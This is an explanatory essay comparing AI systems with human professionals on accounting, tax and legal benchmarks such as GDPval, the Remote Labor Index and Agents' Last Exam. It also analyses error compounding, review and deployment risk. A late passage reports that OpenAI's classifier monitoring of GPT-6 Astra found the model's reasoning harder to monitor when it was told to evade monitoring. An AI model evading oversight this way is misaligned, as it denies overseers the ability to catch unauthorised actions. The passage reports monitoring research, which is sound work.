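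They scored about 37% on average, with individual results from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in less than ten minutes.

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for people to improve on them. It therefore compared the accountants directly with the models:

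| | Average score on the simplified tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Near 0% |
| Twelve CPAs without AI | About 37% |
| GPT-5 | About 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% |

OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, was the first model to score above the licensed accountants' average on these tasks, about two years after GPT-4 passed the multiple-choice part of the CPA exam in May 2023. GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4 passed, could do almost none of the work. This is strong evidence that the exam result had shown little about whether an AI system could close a company's books.

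The two-year interval does not depend much on how good the accountants were. If they had averaged 69% instead of 37%, GPT-5 would still have matched them in August 2025, only a few months after o3. But the interval applies only to short tasks with clear instructions. In 2025, the year o3 overtook the accountants, the models in Penrose's experiment still handled a full year's books badly.

Barton also estimates that each point in a correct answer cost $0.21 with Claude Opus 5 and $10.35 with a human paid the median wage for American accountants, 49 times as much. Part of this gap comes from the accountants' low scores. If they had met every point in the same time, each point would have cost about $3.80, still around 18 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of having someone check the answers.

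### Why licensed accountants averaged 37%

The 37% average doesn't show that the CPA licence is worthless, because everyone in the study had one. Accountants who had failed the exam might have scored 10%, or they might also have scored 37%. The study does show that people with the same licence differed widely on this work. With only 12 participants, the average is uncertain. If their individual averages had a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 53%.

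The tasks were also a poor match for the licence's legal purpose. Only CPAs may audit the financial statements of public companies, and Mercor's benchmark left out auditing. It also left out tax and instead covered the everyday work of bookkeepers and staff accountants. A CPA who mainly does audits or tax returns may rarely close a company's books.

The scores were probably low mainly because of the tasks, which came from a test designed to make AI systems fail. They contained realistic traps that were hard to spot, and several requirements depended on each other, so one overlooked number could ruin most of an answer. Before the study, the task writers expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%. The accountants did about as well as expected of juniors, although some of them, with more than five years' experience, might count as mid-level.

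The conditions also made the tasks harder. Participants had no colleagues to ask and did not know the company's history, whereas an accountant who has closed the same books for a year knows which supplier always sends its bills late. One of the task writers told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

These limits take little away from Claude Opus 5's result, since it had no colleagues or history to draw on either. A perfect score on 20 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and the attempts covered only four tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of accounting work. The tasks also relied on searching many files and following detailed instructions exactly, which Barton acknowledges are the skills at which AI models are strongest. The study did not test talking to clients or deciding what to ask them.

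Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It licenses more than 50,000 tasks written by its experts, and demand for them depends on AI companies believing that its tests reflect real work. Barton writes that Mercor considered not publishing the study because it feared people would misinterpret it, and the article gives several reasons not to conclude that AI can replace accountants. An independent group should still repeat the comparison with more accountants and with tasks from their normal work.

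### Noticing what the client did not ask

Tax advisers often have to point out problems that their clients don't know about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, released on 27 October 2026, tests whether AI systems can do this. Its tax benchmark has 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total. The median assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123. The systems have to produce tax returns, supporting calculations, reviews or advice.

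In one assignment, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether completing its sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates meet this condition. But if the sale fell through and she sold after August 2027, she would have lived there for less than two of the previous five years and could lose the tax break.

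An adviser should mention that deadline even though Anna did not ask about it. OpenAI's Astra model compared the two dates correctly but missed the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus model identified it every time. In another assignment, a company that maintains silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its job log shows crews working in five states, and it may owe tax in each.

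Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the required points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. If each model made five attempts at all 50 assignments, as in the condo example, those rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250. Differences of three or four passes are too small to show which model is best.

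Strict grading also lowers the pass rates. Missing a single required point fails any assignment that has fewer than 20. An adviser who got nine-tenths of a complicated return right would fail too, though in practice a colleague might catch the error before the client signed. Mercor's accountants averaged 37% even with partial credit, so a pass rate near 10% would not necessarily put the models behind human tax advisers. Testing advisers on the same assignments under the same rule would show whether the models are behind.

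Surge AI, like Mercor, sells training data to AI developers, and a test that the best models mostly fail helps the company advertise. That is a reason to be cautious about the headline pass rate, but the condo example doesn't depend on that rate. Anyone can check the tax rule, and an adviser who knew it perfectly could still fail to give Anna the warning she needed.

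## Testing AI systems on the tasks of an occupation

Mercor and Surge AI each tested one kind of work. Other researchers have built tests that cover dozens of occupations, using tasks taken from the work of experienced workers. The AI system has to produce a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a video instead of choosing an answer, which removes one weakness of licensing exams. But each test samples only a small part of any job, and the same system can score 85% on one test and 6% on another.

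### Building a test from a job

Researchers choose occupations, list their tasks and decide how much each task should count, much as a licensing board does. Experienced workers then supply realistic requests, each with its input files and a finished piece of work. Graders score an AI system's attempt either against a rubric or by comparing it with a person's work (the human baseline) without knowing which is which. The researchers also check how often graders agree.

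OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital, as classified by GPT-4o. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, pharmacists and nurses, but not doctors. *JobBench* (2026) instead covers 35 occupations, chosen for a strong wish for automation and for economic importance. An overall score for "professional work" depends on how a test selects its occupations.

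O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, rates how important, relevant and frequent each task is. Patwardhan and colleagues used these ratings to decide which occupations were digital, but not to weight the scores. Experts grade 220 GDPval tasks, five per occupation, so audio technicians count as much as lawyers. The 220 tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks for these occupations, or 14%.

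People can hand over only the inputs and finished work they are allowed to share, and removing private information may also make the files simpler. Researchers also select tasks by difficulty. Mercor kept accounting tasks that leading models had done badly. *JobBench* kept a task only if its AI agents together met more than 90% of the required points across repeated attempts. This ensures that the rubric is achievable, but it also removes work that no AI system can yet do.

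Grading with a rubric gives consistent marks but covers only what the rubric's writer thought of. Experts comparing two pieces of work can notice things a rubric misses, but they may be swayed by taste or recognise which work an AI produced. In GDPval, for example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

GDPval compares AI systems with the expert who wrote the task and knows it well, while Mercor's accountants were working on unfamiliar files. The same performance by a system could therefore look worse than people's in the first kind of comparison and better in the second.

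GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, and those of the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, agreed 94.4% of the time. The higher figure may not mean the grading was more reliable, because chance agreement is also higher on the Remote Labor Index. Two people choosing GDPval's winners by coin toss would agree half the time. In the Remote Labor Index, nearly every AI attempt failed at first, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of attempts would agree 94% of the time. High agreement on obvious failures is weak evidence that graders agree on borderline work.

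### GDPval

GDPval has 1,320 tasks written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the occupation receive the request and the files, then rank unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI runs the test and sells one of the products in it, but in its first results it ranked a competitor's model first.

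Newer models have no published score of this kind. OpenAI's July 2026 tables for GPT-5.6 used Artificial Analysis' version of the test, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, and its September table for GPT-6 Astra left GDPval out. Artificial Analysis' version compares AI systems with one another and converts the results to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,830. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain.

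According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges scores one attempt at each of the 220 tasks, and the scale is set by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would beat that model about 82% of the time. No person has a rating on this scale, so it can't show how far any of these systems is ahead of or behind an expert.

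### Agents' Last Exam

Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, built a test that a program could score. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, which more than 250 experts helped build. The experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The AI system works on a remote computer with the relevant professional software, and a program compares its output with a hidden reference or checks it against a rubric.

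Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, but it limits what the test can include. Sun, Han and colleagues reject the task "design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but they accept reproducing an existing game because a program can compare the two versions. Much of a lawyer's work is also hard to check objectively. One of the sample legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules, which is real work but involves little advice. Bar examiners narrowed their exam in a similar way when they tested negotiation through questions whose answers they could defend.

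In the original results, published in June 2026, the average system fully completed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks. Scores have risen since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a November leaderboard covering 122 public tasks, has these systems at the top:

| System | Tasks fully completed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
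| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The leader completed 56 of the 122 tasks, or 45.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 55%. GPT-6 Astra completed 52, which is too small a difference to show which is better. Only two of the tasks involve legal work, so the result provides almost no evidence about performance in law.

The published figures for GPT-6 Astra vary far more than that. An earlier Snorkel AI table gave a pass rate of 34.2%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3%. With the two figures in the table above, the four results on the same exam range from 34% to 73%. They differ at least partly because the task set has changed and because some of them count unfinished work.

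Sun, Han and colleagues kept about 90% of the tasks private so that developers could not train on them. But the November leaderboard uses public tasks, which developers can train on.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on jobs that clients paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI run it. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, though half cost $200 or less. Many involve video, audio, architecture or 3D models.

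Three graders compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At launch in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, according to the latest published scores, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its price per word is higher.

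An AI system can't easily replace the graders. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human graders on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to discover that. The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress but not to determine whether a client would accept the work.

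### Why the scores differ so much

OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety have both tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The Agents' Last Exam and Elo figures come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

| System | GDPval, wins or ties against experts | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1,494 | 46.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 1,600 | 45.2% | 8.3% |
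| Claude Fable 5 | – | 1,760 | 40.5% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but on almost none of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work is more likely to explain this gap than the standard for success, which is nearly the same in both because a tie with a professional's work counts. GDPval tasks mostly require research and documents, while the freelance projects often require a polished video or an accurate 3D model. Report writing and data retrieval, which are close to typical GDPval tasks, were among the earliest successes in the Remote Labor Index.

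The time a project takes people only partly explains how well AI systems do on it. In GDPval, AI systems did worse on tasks that took people longer, but in the Remote Labor Index, their success rate did not fall on projects that took freelancers longer. For example, a model that finishes hours of coding work in minutes may be unable to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly.

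The scoring rule matters more for Agents' Last Exam, where an answer that gets three-quarters of the marks still counts as a failure in the pass rate. A grader comparing two documents may prefer the better one even though both contain errors.

The tests also rank the systems differently. GPT-5.5 is first of the three on Agents' Last Exam and last on both the Elo scale and the Remote Labor Index. This difference may not be stable, because Fable 5 scores 48.7% on Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's September table, up from 40.5% in July. Scores also depend on the software around a model and its time and spending limits. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that early Remote Labor Index results understated what the systems could do, because they had an hour per project and little of the software they needed.

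### What a GDPval score assumes

Judging competence at a job from a task-based test takes the same four steps of reasoning as judging it from a bar exam, which is easy to forget because the tasks look so much like work. Suppose a law firm reads GPT-5.5's result of 84.9% as evidence that the model can do a new lawyer's job.

Scoring, the first step, is reasonably sound because specialists judged real pieces of work, but it isn't precise. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5, an earlier model, had lost, those experts preferred the model's work in 23% of cases.

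The 84.9% figure generalizes less well to any one profession, because it averages over 44 occupations and only five of the 220 tasks are for lawyers. If a system succeeded on four of those five, its true success rate on similar legal tasks could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Even the full set's 30 tasks per occupation would leave a wide margin of error.

Extrapolation means assuming that a system that writes good documents on request would also do the rest of the job well. Joan Pruett's bakery client might ask her for a letter demanding $3,000 from the oven dealer. GDPval could supply the contract, the dealer's message and that request, then have lawyers compare the system's letter with hers. The system's letter might be better written and still be a mistake. The dealer had only warned of a delay, so a phone call might have been the right next step, but the test would already have set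 the letter as the task.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges this gap and gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief would help. OpenAI measured part of the gap by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out things like where to find the data, and experts rated GPT-5's work lower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at asking questions when the answer could change the result, but a test with one request and one reply can't measure this.

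For the same reason, GDPval does not test revision. A client who reads Pruett's first draft may object to its tone or mention for the first time that he wants to keep buying from the dealer. Agents' Last Exam also scores one finished output, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with clients.

Rare, serious errors barely affect an average. A letter that misses a legal deadline counts as one loss, just like a letter with an ugly layout. The tests also leave out responsibility. Pruett signs her letter, can lose her licence over it and has to deal with the dealer's reply. The AI system's work ends when it delivers the file, and someone else has to take responsibility for it.

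The decision step has no pass mark. The expert in a GDPval comparison usually has far more experience than a new lawyer, so matching the expert's work is a much higher standard than minimum competence. But a system that matches experts 85% of the time could produce dangerous work in the other 15%, or work that is only slightly worse. A firm would need to know which before deciding what score was good enough.

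### Ten steps at 90% each

Work done in stages makes the gap between a task score and a finished job easier to see. Suppose that Pruett's firm uses an AI system to handle a contract dispute in ten steps, from reading the file to drafting the settlement, and that it gets each step right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all ten steps are right is:

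0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

So about two matters in three contain at least one mistake. To get all ten steps right in 90% of matters, the system would need to be about 99% accurate at each step.

Checking can change this a great deal. Suppose a reviewer looks at every step, catches a fixed share of the errors, corrects those perfectly and introduces no new ones.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Each step right after checking | All ten steps right |
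|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

The firm could instead check only the finished work. 35% of matters would be right the first time. If the reviewer caught 80% of the faulty ones, 52% of all matters would have to be redone and 13% would reach the client with a mistake. That is fewer than the 18% with a check at every step, but the firm would have to redo half its work. The reviewer might also catch less than 80%, because an early misreading is harder to spot once nine later steps depend on it.

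A checker that shares the system's misunderstandings helps less. If the reviewer were another copy of the same model, and half the errors came from misunderstandings both copies shared, it could catch at most the other half. Catching 80% of those would make each step right 94% of the time. All ten steps would then be right 54% of the time, compared with 82% with an equally careful independent reviewer.

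A system that gets 90% of steps right would complete about 35% of ten-step matters if its errors were independent, but real errors seldom are. It would complete 90% of matters if all its errors fell in one matter out of ten, and none if every matter contained exactly one error. A per-step score alone can't distinguish these cases, so a firm needs to test whole matters.

Checking also helps in practice. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a second AI agent criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would. In GDPval, researchers told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, and a computer judge chose the best of four attempts. Experts then preferred its work five percentage points more often. Both methods work best on faults visible in the output, such as text cut off at the edge of a slide, and neither would recover a fact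 the client never mentioned.

### Deciding whether to use a system

Any estimate of the time an AI system saves should include the time spent checking its work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. If an expert redid every attempt that lost to the human version, GPT-5 would save about 11% of the time, although it produced its work 90 times as fast as a person. On the same assumptions, an expert using a system with GPT-5.5's score would need 109 + 0.151 × 404 minutes, or about 170, which is less than half the time the task takes without AI. Nearly two-thirds of those 170 minutes would be spent reviewing. Brand and Burnham likewise expect professionals to spend a growing share of their time delegating and checking.

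#### Worst cases

The saving assumes that the reviewer catches every bad answer. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, which includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so roughly 1.8% of all its answers were catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, a firm would let through about one catastrophic answer for every 550 that GPT-5 gave.

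By Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates, using GPT-5 and redoing its failures would save about $54 per task. If catastrophic mistakes cost $30,000 on average, they would cancel that saving. A marketing department might never make a mistake that expensive, but a hospital could easily make a worse one. The estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes by both GPT-5 and people, and a fair decision would count both.

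Few tests check for such errors directly. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven tests of professional work and finds a safety component in only one, AutomationBench. That test hides company rules and misleading records in simulated office software, then checks what the system has changed by the end. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ordinary tests are also too short to rule out rare errors. A system that made no catastrophic mistake in 220 tasks could still make one in about 1.4% of tasks. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, a firm would need about 3,000 tasks without such a mistake, more than twice as many as GDPval contains.

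#### Errors that every copy shares

Suppose a court changes a filing deadline and each of 1,000 lawyers has a 1% chance of missing the change. About ten will miss it, and their colleagues or opponents may notice. If all 1,000 rely on one AI system that has a 1% chance of missing it, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of them will miss it and a 1% chance that all of them will.

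AI systems don't always repeat themselves exactly, so real cases will fall somewhere between these extremes. But repeated attempts can fail in the same way. In Surge AI's condo example, Astra missed the deadline in every attempt, so asking it again would not have helped the client, but asking Opus would have. One advantage of a shared error over a thousand separate ones is that a developer who finds it can correct it for everyone.

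An average score does not show the risk that several AI systems will fail on the same tasks, because it treats each task as a separate event. A profession that relied on two or three systems would need to know whether they had this problem, and a firm can find out by comparing their answers one by one.

#### Monitoring in use

A test result applies to one version of a system with particular settings. On the November leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 26.5% with partial credit and reasoning switched off. In July, OpenAI had reported 50.3% for the same model. A firm therefore needs to test the settings it will use, and test again when the provider replaces the model.

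OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra in use with classifiers, programs that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop it. In tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The classifiers are meant to catch a system that exceeds its permissions and would not detect a misreading of a contract, so the firm has to find those errors itself.

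Random checks are useful for estimating how often common errors occur, but they are likely to miss rare ones. If 2% of files contain a serious mistake, a reviewer who reads 50 random files a month has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in 500, the chance falls to about 10%. A firm would do better to review every file in which a mistake could cause someone to lose a home or a legal right, and randomly sample the rest. It would also need to record complaints and corrections, because some mistakes, such as advice to sue a dealer who had not broken the contract, may be discovered only months after the letter goes out.
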